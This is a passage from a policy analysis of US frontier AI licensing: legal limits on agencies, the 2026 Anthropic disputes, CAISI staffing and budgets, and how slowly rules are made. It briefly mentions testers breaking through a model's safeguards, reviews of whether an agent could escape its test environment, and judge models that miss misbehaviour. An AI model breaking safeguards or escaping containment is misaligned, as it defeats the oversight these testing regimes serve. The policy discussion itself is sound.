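The major questions doctrine requires clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. If the FTC announced that releasing any frontier model without its approval was an "unfair practice," a court would doubt that Congress had intended this when it wrote those general words decades earlier. A statute that plainly lets an agency refuse licenses would be much less open to this objection. The doctrine weakens Trump's claim that existing laws are enough, at least for licensing.

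A third limit is on how much Congress may leave to an agency. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service because Congress had set out a general policy and boundaries for the agency that runs it. The Court has not struck down a federal statute for delegating too much to an agency since 1935, but Sanders and Casar's bill would still invite a challenge, because their department would have authority over the definition of "advanced" AI and people who broke the pause could go to prison.

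The U.S. House of Representatives bill is safer on this point. When deciding whether to raise a threshold, the under secretary must aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the others. The under secretary must consider efficiency gains, training costs and inflation, and must publish the reasons at least every two years.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own judges to fine someone for fraud, because the Constitution entitles the accused to a jury. If a developer falsely told the AI agency that it had repaired a dangerous flaw, the agency would probably have to seek the fine in federal court. It might still be able to use its own judges to fine a developer for a purely technical violation, such as a missing incident log, because the Court left standing an older decision on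 workplace safety fines. *Jarkesy* is less of an obstacle to an order suspending a model, since that isn't a fine.

The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by having the attorney general, or in some cases a state attorney general, sue for penalties. This adds another official whom the president can fire, although the states could still sue if the Justice Department chose not to.

### Whether a license restricts speech

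Will Duffield's charge that permits are a prior restraint has some support in case law. In the 1990s, the government required a license to export encryption software, and posting it online counted as export. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the rules restrained speech unlawfully, because programmers use source code to express ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

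The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment protects much of what AI models produce, because companies may express views through their models and users have a right to receive information. On this view, refusing to license a chatbot is somewhat like refusing to license a newspaper.

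Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disagreed in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argued that a developer can't foresee most of what its model will write, so the output doesn't communicate the developer's ideas. Courts have also distinguished what software expresses from what it does. In 2001, a federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. A license that depends on whether a model can break into computer networks also concerns what the software does.

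The reply is weaker for other criteria. Altman suggested in 2023 that the government might license models that could manipulate people's beliefs. Officials who applied that test would have to judge which kinds of persuasion were acceptable, which is close to judging opinions. Even when the government may license speech, the Supreme Court has required short deadlines and prompt access to a judge since *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A drafter who expects a First Amendment challenge should include both safeguards and limit the licensing criteria to measurable dangers such as cyberattacks.

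### The government's dispute with Anthropic

A president who can dismiss the regulator can also press it to punish a company or favor a competitor. The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is the best evidence on how serious this danger is, although officials used purchasing and export laws rather than an AI licensing law.

Anthropic, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract, refused to let its Claude models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that the contract allow "all lawful use." In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, and his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Contractors could no longer use the products in their work for the department.

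Anthropic sued over Hegseth's use of the two statutes. In August, a federal judge in California ruled for the company on one of them and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about how officials should use AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

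On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, rejecting Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November.

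The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference. The law in the California case covers sabotage by "an adversary," which did not fit an American supplier openly enforcing its contract. The law in the Washington case covers manipulation of a product by "any person," and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could qualify. A vague licensing standard would give officials similar discretion. The FRONTIER Act's test of whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk is vague enough that an official could reach either answer for many models.

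The June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are weaker evidence of political punishment. They were the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It said the method it had reviewed found only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

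But officials had some reason to worry. A tester at Britain's AI Security Institute had said days earlier that his team broke through some of Fable 5's safeguards within hours, and the Wall Street Journal reported that a warning from Amazon had alarmed the Commerce Department, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That summer, the administration also asked OpenAI to limit access to a model. No court has found that the June controls were retaliation.

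When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that "a license is no longer required" to export the models or share them with foreigners, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The controls thus worked much like an AI license whose conditions the company and officials settled in private.

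Anthropic still wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, agreed that the government must be able to stop a release in extraordinary situations, but wanted to protect those decisions from "impulse and political favoritism," according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*.

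Favoritism is harder to challenge than punishment. A company that loses its license can sue, but if officials approve a friendly company's dangerous model, there may be nobody with an injury a court will recognize. The Center for AI Policy's bill would let a deputy sue a lenient administrator, but after *Slaughter* the president could probably fire that deputy too.

### What a drafter can still do

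Fixed terms no longer guarantee that an official can stay, but if commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, a new president who wants different people has to fire the old ones publicly and get the Senate to confirm replacements. Congress could also require written reasons for firing a commissioner. It already requires 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before a president removes an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025 without that notice. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

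An inspector general could still check whether the AI agency treats similar companies alike. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, is harder for a president to influence than an inspector general. The FRONTIER Act would have the office report each year on the market for private assessors, and Congress could also have it compare how long each developer waits for a decision and what conditions the agency imposes.

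Requiring technical advice may be the most useful protection. Congress could require the agency's scientists to write an assessment before the head decides, and require the head to publish an explanation of any disagreement. The head could still overrule them, but a judge reviewing a ban would see if the testers had considered the model safe. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this kind. The FRONTIER Act, however, requires the commerce secretary to prepare a technical assessment before a final emergency order only if the department has published relevant methods, so a secretary could skip the assessment by publishing none.

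Deadlines protect a disfavored company from an official who never answers its application. They also matter in court. The appeals court ruled almost seven months after Hegseth's March designation, a delay that could be half the commercial life of a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act requires a quick schedule but sets no date for a ruling. Congress could ask for a decision within 60 days and let the judge see classified evidence in private, so the government could not delay the case by claiming secrecy.

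## Hiring and paying technical staff

A law that requires an agency's scientists to assess a model before the agency's head bans it is of little use unless the agency has scientists who can do the assessment. Few people have the right experience, and frontier developers pay them several times what the government normally can. In 2026 CAISI, the government's only dedicated testing office for frontier models, had a $10 million allocation and lost two directors in about three months.

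### What the staff would do

Private assessors and other agencies can do some of a regulator's testing, but officials need to be able to check the results, and only officials can write rules or issue orders.

| Work | Main tasks | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Design tests for dangerous capabilities, run them and study how the model behaved | Machine learning, software engineering, and biology, chemistry or hacking |
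| Security review | Check whether a thief could copy the weights or an agent could escape its test environment | Offensive and defensive cybersecurity, data-center engineering |
| Incident analysis | Reconstruct a failure from computer logs and find its cause | Digital forensics, machine learning, accident investigation |
| Rule drafting | Turn technical findings into requirements, estimate their cost and answer public comments | Administrative law, economics, technical writing |
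| Litigation | Defend rules and orders in court and seek penalties | Trial and appellate law, expert testimony |

Evaluators are probably the hardest to find. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that testers have to experiment with the software around a model to see everything the model can do. They may then read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to learn whether it failed because the task was too hard or because the question was flawed. Testing agents takes even more work. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who argued against licensing in 2023, gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake along the way. A tester who checked only the booking would miss the mistake.

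### The pay gap

Most white-collar federal employees are paid under the General Schedule, which has 15 grades and had a pay ceiling of $197,200 in 2026. NIST uses its own pay bands, but they don't raise pay much. Its fiscal 2027 budget request includes salaries of $143,913 or $169,279 for new AI research scientists, depending on the band. These salaries match the lowest steps of General Schedule grades 14 and 15 in Washington. A "senior cyber offense specialist" would earn the same.

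The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, on top of salaries. A few very large awards may raise that average, and the shares could lose value. But Anthropic's job advertisements in 2025 commonly offered research engineers salaries over $300,000, so the gap with federal pay is large even without stock.

Congress lets NIST hire critical technical experts outside the normal pay rules, but only 15 of them. A Senate bill would extend this authority through 2035, according to Congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

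Agencies can also borrow people. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or nonprofit can lend an employee to the government for up to two years, with a possible extension to four, and may keep paying the person's salary. The law doesn't cover loans from ordinary companies. CAISI also takes guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. These arrangements suit short projects, but a regulator that relied on them would keep losing the people who knew its cases.

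### From application to first day

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, put the average time to hire at about 101 days in fiscal 2023, against a target of 80. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* blames the delay on rigid rules for ranking and interviewing candidates, which Congress and earlier administrations adopted to prevent favoritism. An agency with direct-hire authority can skip much of the ranking. OPM granted that authority for several kinds of AI job in December 2023.

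An evaluator waiting for a security clearance can do only unclassified work. In late 2024, even the fastest 90% of new top secret cases took about eight months on average.

Shareholdings are a further obstacle for people from frontier developers. Federal criminal law bars officials from working on a matter that would affect their own finances or a spouse's. An exemption for small holdings covers only shares in publicly traded companies. An engineer with $2 million in shares of a private developer would need to sell them or get a waiver before reviewing its models. Employees of private companies can often sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. The government can let officials who must sell defer the tax on their gains, but this doesn't help them find a buyer.

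### A hiring drive, then cuts

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI began a federal hiring drive. The administration promised to hire 100 AI professionals by the summer of 2024, and announced more than 150 hires by the end of April and about 250 by October. The drive showed that agencies could attract AI staff, but the count included people in supporting roles across the whole government, so it is a poor measure of how many hires could test a frontier model.

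The next administration cut technical staff in early 2025. It closed 18F, a team that built software for agencies, and dismissed many probationary employees, who have little job protection because they are new. Axios reported in February that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 of them. NIST dismissed about 70, but the prospect of larger cuts gave recent AI hires a reason to look elsewhere. At a later House hearing, members raised the loss of nearly 500 federal technology employees, PYMNTS reports. Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked how the administration could recruit technologists after firing others.

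In December 2025, the Office of Personnel Management announced the US Tech Force, which was to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two years at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. About 25,000 people expressed interest within days, which suggests that many engineers will consider public service. But the program mainly supplies agencies with people to modernize their software, and a two-year term is short for an AI regulator because an evaluator might spend the first eight months waiting for a clearance.

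### CAISI in 2026

The AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, made its best-known appointment in April 2024. Cooper (2024), in *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*, reported that Paul Christiano would oversee the institute's evaluations of models for national security risks. Christiano founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and had earlier led safety research at OpenAI.

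Two years later, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as CAISI's director, then replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official said the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that, according to the Washington Post, the department replaced Burns because the White House had realized he used to work for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. If the Post is right, the government dropped a qualified director because of his previous employer. That would discourage applicants from the few companies where people learn to build frontier models.

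A Commerce Department spokesman announced Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, as the new director of CAISI. Fall resigned in July after three months. A department official said that everyone had understood his appointment to be temporary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while he looked for a permanent director. Christiano had reportedly also left by late July.

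In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Channel NewsAsia's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributes the plan to a report in The Information, which cited a White House official. The move might give the center's findings more influence, but it would also take experienced people out of a very small office. The Associated Press reported in November that the office still had no permanent leader.

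NIST's budget request lists 93 posts in 2026 for all of the agency's AI work, including the center's, but doesn't give the center's own headcount. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, so $10 million would pay for 28 people, with nothing left for computing.

The statement accompanying the 2026 appropriation gives NIST at least $55 million for AI and allows "up to $10,000,000" of it to go to CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on CAISI. IFP puts CAISI's resources at about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

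A larger budget has bipartisan support. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The administration then requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, including funding for 34 new posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). With the extra money, NIST expects to publish 8 reports on frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029, compared with 4 or 5 without it. Only about a third of the first-year increase would go to pay and benefits, with most of the rest going to contracts, equipment and other running costs.

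### What the House drafts would provide

The June 2026 U.S. House draft of the Great American AI Act would let the commerce secretary hire scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the normal rules and pay them up to the vice president's official salary, about $292,000 in 2026. It would also remove NIST's limit of 15 critical technical experts. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for the center and let it charge fees to large developers and private assessors. The center's director would have to tell Congress each year which skills the center lacked.

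The draft's one serious weakness as a recruiting measure is that the section establishing the center would expire after three years. A researcher deciding whether to leave a well-paid job would have to trust Congress to renew it.

The FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced seven weeks later, includes neither the money nor the hiring powers. It provides only a narrow power to charge registration fees. Its main rules would still be due within 180 days. If the office advertised its first jobs on the day the bill became law and hired at the 2023 average speed, the new staff would arrive 79 days before the deadline. Lawyers and scientists on loan from other parts of the Commerce Department would have to do most of the early drafting.

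Even an authorization of $100 million a year would not pay salaries until Congress appropriated the money in a separate law. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized more than $15 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9 billion. Appropriations can also come late. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a committee draft on November 12. When Congress is late, it usually passes a stopgap that keeps spending near the previous year's level and bars new programs. A new office could therefore exist in law for months before it could hire.

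### A budget for 100 technical staff

This example uses IFP's cost per technical employee, which assumes pay near the General Schedule ceiling. The other figures are assumptions chosen to show the scale.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 100 people at $350,000 | $35.0 million |
| Lawyers, economists and rule writers | 25 people at $300,000 | $7.5 million |
| Managers and support staff | 15 people at $200,000 | $3.0 million |
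| Tests on developers' models | 20 models, 50,000 runs each, $5 a run | $5.0 million |
| Rented AI chips for open-weight models and experiments | 200 chips at $2.50 an hour, all year | $4.4 million |
| National laboratories and outside specialists | Fixed contracts | $7.0 million |
| Rooms and equipment for classified work | Fixed cost | $3.0 million |
| **Total** | | **$64.9 million** |

The full sum authorized in the June draft would comfortably cover this. The administration's $27 million request would cover about two-fifths of it, and the center's current allocation would pay for little more than the computing. IFP estimates that a fully equipped CAISI would cost $84 million, partly because IFP includes more work on international standards and cooperation with industry. Its minimal version, at $26 million, would run basic tests but have little capacity for anything else.

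Suppose 60 of the 100 technical staff are evaluators, 15 review security, 15 analyze incidents and 10 help with rules and court cases. Half the evaluators develop new tests. The other 30 form five teams, and each team needs ten weeks to examine a model, study the results and write a report. Together the teams can evaluate about 20 models a year, which is enough for a thorough look at each major American release and several foreign ones.

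This budget is too small for the agency to approve every update. If six developers each changed a model once a month, the agency would face 72 versions a year. It also couldn't keep inspectors permanently inside the companies, since four at each of six developers would take 24 people, more than the whole security team. The Center for AI Policy's model bill, which requires four permits for each high-concern model, would need a much larger staff. The budget also leaves out large laboratory experiments to test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen.

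The agency's new posts would be empty for part of the first year. For this reason, NIST's request assumes that its 34 new posts will provide only 25 years of work in 2027. At the same rate, 100 posts would provide about 75 years of work.

Raising the salaries of 30 of the most senior staff from $195,000 to $290,000 would add about $3 million, less than 5% of the budget. Matching OpenAI's average stock award for all 100 technical staff would cost $150 million, more than twice the budget. Congress can't realistically close the pay gap, but it can narrow it cheaply for the posts where it matters most if it changes the law on pay as well as the appropriation.

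### Britain's experience

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a government can recruit technical staff at government salaries, which skeptics say is impossible. It began in 2023 as a government task force. When the investor Ian Hogarth became its chair that June, the responsible department had one full-time frontier AI researcher. By 2025 the institute said it had more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI.

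The institute advertised technical posts in 2025 at up to about £145,000, or roughly $190,000. That is far above normal British civil service pay but slightly below the General Schedule ceiling, so salary alone can't explain why the American center, CAISI, is so much smaller. Part of the reason is that CAISI has less money to hire people. The Associated Press puts its budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does, though tests don't cost more because a country is larger.

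Some of Britain's advantages would be hard to copy. Pay in London is lower than in San Francisco, so researchers there give up less by joining the government. The task force had the prime minister's personal backing and could hire quickly. The institute also gives its staff early access to important models and lets them publish much of their research, which matters to scientists who could earn more elsewhere. It isn't a regulator, so it has never had to find people willing to work on inspections and hearings.

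Still, the American record supports the same conclusion. Christiano joined the government in 2024, and Burns was willing to join in 2026. Keeping such people has been harder, and a higher salary would not have kept Burns in the job.

### Fees, outside assessors and automated tests

Industry fees could give an agency a steadier income. If six developers split the example budget equally, each would pay about $11 million a year, or 0.2% for a company with $5 billion in revenue. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it oversees. Under the June draft, the center could spend its fees without waiting for an annual appropriation. However, it would first have to set them through notice-and-comment rulemaking, so Congress would still have to fund the first year or two. Fees also wouldn't resolve the problems with clearances or the pay ceiling, and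 an agency that depends on a handful of companies for its income might hesitate to shut one of them down.

Private assessors such as the FRONTIER Act's IVOs can pay market salaries and let their staff live near the developers. Scott Kupor, who heads OPM and is vice chair of the president's Super Intelligence Force, has suggested that outside auditors report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The government would then have to run fewer tests. But the assessors would recruit from the same small group of experts as the agency, and could outbid it for the people it needs to check their work. Officials who couldn't repeat at least some of the tests would have to trust the assessors' results.

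Automation could save the most labor. The 20 models in the example would produce a million test runs a year. If a person needed ten minutes to read the record of each run, reading them all would take more than 90 full-time staff. AI models can already do much of this reading. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one model probes another in simulated conversations and a judge model scores the results. An agency could use such a tool to find suspicious runs for its experts to study.

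The judge model may miss a kind of misbehavior that nobody told it to look for, or share a blind spot with the model under test. Two people checking a random 2% of the records would probably miss rare cases too. If a model did something dangerous once in every 100,000 runs and the judge missed it each time, the year's records would contain about ten cases, and the readers would have less than a one-in-five chance of seeing any of them. The agency would therefore need its own expert evaluators to keep trying to fool the judge model with planted examples.

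## Keeping the rules current as AI changes

An agency's evaluators can use a better test as soon as they have built it. Changing a binding rule takes much longer, because officials must publish a draft, answer comments and prepare to defend the result in court. Critics of an AI agency complain that law arrives too late and that rules then stay the same for too long. Fixing one problem can worsen the other, since a rule that officials rush out in time for this year's models may still be in force, and badly out of date, ten years later.

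### Late laws and frozen rules

In a 2011 book, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gave two reasons for the "pacing problem," the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law. Legislators often write laws as if technology will not change, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust.

Acting sooner has its own drawback, now called the Collingridge dilemma after the British scholar David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can easily redirect it but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology and change is expensive. A legislator who wrote an AI law in 2023 might have concentrated on chatbots that give dangerous answers and left out agents that break into other companies' computers.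 One who waited until 2026 knew about the agents but faced a much larger industry.

The second complaint is that an agency's rules ossify, meaning they become slow and costly to change. Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, argued in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992) that new procedures and outside reviews had burdened rulemaking so much that agencies were looking for ways around it. He explained how this happened to a Senate subcommittee in *Justice Denied* (2013). The Administrative Procedure Act requires only that an agency give notice, allow comments and concisely explain the final rule. Courts then began to require a detailed answer to every important comment, while Congress and successive presidents added studies of costs and of effects on small businesses. Companies hire consultants to attack every detail of a draft, and officials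 have to answer them all because a judge might send back the whole rule over one point.

Officials who have been through the process of writing a rule have little reason to start again. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review its air quality standards every five years, but McGarity said the agency had rarely finished on time unless someone sued. The FRONTIER Act would have the under secretary review the rules for developers' safety frameworks every year.

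### How long federal rules take

The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined 16 major or otherwise significant rules. They took about four years on average, with a range of about one year to nearly 14. The rules came from only four agencies and departments, and the office cautioned that they did not represent all federal rules.

Jason and Susan Yackee, scholars of political science and law at the University of Wisconsin, doubt that ossification is common. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) traced 2,792 draft rules that the Interior Department published between 1950 and 1990. Before 1976, the department finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days of publishing the draft. Afterward it finished only about 40% within 200 days, but about 90% within two years. It also issued over 50% more rules a year than before and abandoned hardly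 any more of its drafts. The Yackees reached a similar conclusion about state governments in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025), which draws on a survey of 1,460 agency leaders.

Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that most federal rules are minor and that only high-stakes ones ossify. He put the number of economically significant rules at about 100 a year. He also objected that the Yackees measured only from the date the department published a draft, which left out the years officials spend preparing one. He cited a study of 90 EPA rules that took an average of four years before the draft and a year and a half after it. But he admitted that nobody had systematically measured a large sample of high-stakes rules.

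The advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that an economically significant rule takes about two and a half years from its first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda, and almost four years at the EPA, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016).

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. McGarity conceded that the process works reasonably well for minor rules and even for many major ones. He called rules "high stakes" only in cases such as a new regulatory program or a precedent with large economic consequences. The first binding rules for frontier AI would fit both descriptions, so the Interior Department's record is a poor guide to how long they would take. The time before a rule is drafted also matters more for a new agency. *Handmaidens of the Legislature*, a study of regulatory timing, found that agencies routinely take years, and sometimes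 decades, to issue rules after Congress gives them new authority.

Researchers know less about which step causes the delay. An early study of 150 EPA rules found almost no link between White House review and how long a rulemaking took, according to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012). Exempting an AI agency from that review might therefore save less time than supporters of the exemption expect.

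### A 180-day deadline and a seven-week lead

The research group Epoch AI calculated in 2026 that frontier models hold the lead for a median of about seven weeks. If every model led for exactly that long, roughly this many new models would take the lead during a rulemaking:

| Length of the rulemaking | Basis | New leading models |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | The FRONTIER Act's deadline | Almost 4 |
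| 2.5 years | Public Citizen's average for economically significant rules | 19 |
| 4 years | GAO's average for 16 rules | 30 |
| 5.5 years | The EPA study that Pierce cites | 41 |

Even the 180-day deadline may be unrealistic. The White House can normally take up to 90 days to review a draft rule and up to 90 more to review the final version. If it used all of that time, no time would be left to write the draft or read comments. The U.S. House bill also requires three rulemakings in the same 180 days, on safety frameworks, private assessors and which model changes count as substantial.

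How much the delay matters depends on what the rule specifies. If the rule lists benchmarks for classifying a model as dangerous, several new models may have passed all of them before the rule takes effect. A rule that requires companies to explain how they test for cyberattack capabilities doesn't become obsolete when a new leading model is released.

Congress can also write duties that take effect without an agency rule. The FRONTIER Act's one-year deadline for safety frameworks, for example, would apply even if the under secretary's rules were late. But the private assessors, or IVOs, could not start work until the licensing rules existed.

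### The nuclear record

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has licensed civilian reactors since 1975, wrote most of its rules for reactors cooled by ordinary water. Companies that later developed other kinds of reactors had to follow requirements that didn't fit or ask for exemptions, which the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, calls inefficient and unpredictable.

For example, the NRC expected to finish an emergency planning rule suited to new reactors by April 2020. Its staff completed their work in December 2021, but the commissioners still had not voted in August 2023, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Organizations Call on NRC to Act on Delayed Rule* (2023). Several companies prepared two sets of documents because they didn't know which rule would apply. The NRC published the new rule in November 2023, over three and a half years late. Much of the delay happened after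 the technical work was complete, so more engineers would not have prevented it.

In 2019, Congress told the NRC to write a licensing system for every type of reactor. The system, Part 53, took effect seven years later, in April 2026. The commission still finished it about 21 months before Congress's deadline, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026).

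The ADVANCE Act of 2024 reduced licensing fees and created prizes for new reactor technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). It also required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The NRC has since set schedules of 6 to 18 months for contested license hearings, which often used to take years. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) attributes that change to both the act and an executive order President Trump signed in May 2025.

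Trump's order gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations. The commission normally handles three to six rulemakings a year, each lasting five to seven years, but by May 2026 it had 33 under way. Nieh acknowledged that some would miss the target. In July the NRC proposed the largest piece of the rewrite, a 553-page document that combines 17 changes. Nieh expected the commissioners to take up the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027 (POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026)).

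A narrower rule lets applicants reuse data from government demonstration reactors. The NRC proposed it on April 2, received 136 comments and finished it on October 22, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* (2026). The NRC, an experienced agency under heavy presidential pressure, needed 203 days to get from a published draft to a final rule. The FRONTIER Act would give a new office 180 days to write a draft and finalize it.

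Critics of licensing see the NRC as proof that a regulator can stifle a technology. Trump points out in his order that the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, while only two authorized since then have entered commercial operation. The other explanation is that utilities stopped wanting reactors. Growth in electricity demand slowed in the 1970s, borrowing became expensive, and natural gas later became cheap. The NRC licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, but companies finished two, abandoned two half-built in 2017, and left the other ten unstarted for years.

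Those 14 licenses make it hard to blame licensing alone, although the NRC's requirements also affect what a reactor costs to build. The record better supports the narrower claim that rules written around one design delay other designs, and that officials may take years to fix those rules without outside pressure. Such delays should worry anyone drafting AI rules, because a model may be commercially useful for little more than a year, while a reactor runs for decades.

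Speed also has drawbacks. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC's most experienced staff had been leaving. Opponents of the data rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared it would weaken independent review, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* (2026). The NRC replied that applicants must still meet the same safety requirements.

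### A compute threshold over four years

When President Biden's order used the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, no publicly known model had reached it. Two trends have since made that number less meaningful. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used to train leading models grows about fourfold a year. Its researchers also found that, between 2012 and 2023, the computation a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months, though the true figure could be 5 to 14 months.

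Suppose Congress adopts the threshold when the leading model uses 2 × 10^26 operations, and both trends continue.

| Time after enactment | Computation to match the original model | Computation of a new leading model |
|---|---|---|
| At enactment | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 8 months | 1 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 2 years | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^27 |
| 4 years | 3 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^28 |

After eight months, a developer could match the original model without exceeding the threshold. After four years, it would need about 3% of the threshold. By then, if the original model was dangerous enough to regulate, the law would miss many equally dangerous ones. It would also cover more and more models no longer near the frontier. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 10 models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

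The FRONTIER Act addresses only one of these errors. The under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, so Congress would need to pass another law to cover a dangerous model that used less computation. If officials raised the threshold to 10^27 after two years, a developer could match the original model using a fortieth of the computation needed to reach the new threshold. The bill requires officials to consider efficiency gains, but those gains are mainly a reason to lower the threshold.

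The sponsors' one-way rule protects small developers from officials who might steadily expand their own authority. Congress could keep some of that protection by letting officials lower the threshold, but never below a set minimum, such as 10^25. Each reduction would still require a rulemaking. Officials could react faster if they could designate a particular model because of its test results, as the NSA director does for voluntary reviews under Trump's June order, but they would first have to know that the model existed.

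Computation is an imperfect measure of capability even at the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, a less capable model. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after a customer asks a question, but the bill's definition doesn't count that computation.

### Covering companies instead of models

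In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating developers according to characteristics such as their total spending on AI research. A company that spends $10 billion a year on AI is likely to be near the frontier whatever training method it uses. The law would also apply to everything the company does with its models, including internal experiments. Companies would know in advance that they were covered, and officials would not have to revise the definition whenever training became more efficient.

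This approach fails when a small company builds a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by learning from a larger company's published work. It could also burden a large company whose research poses little risk.

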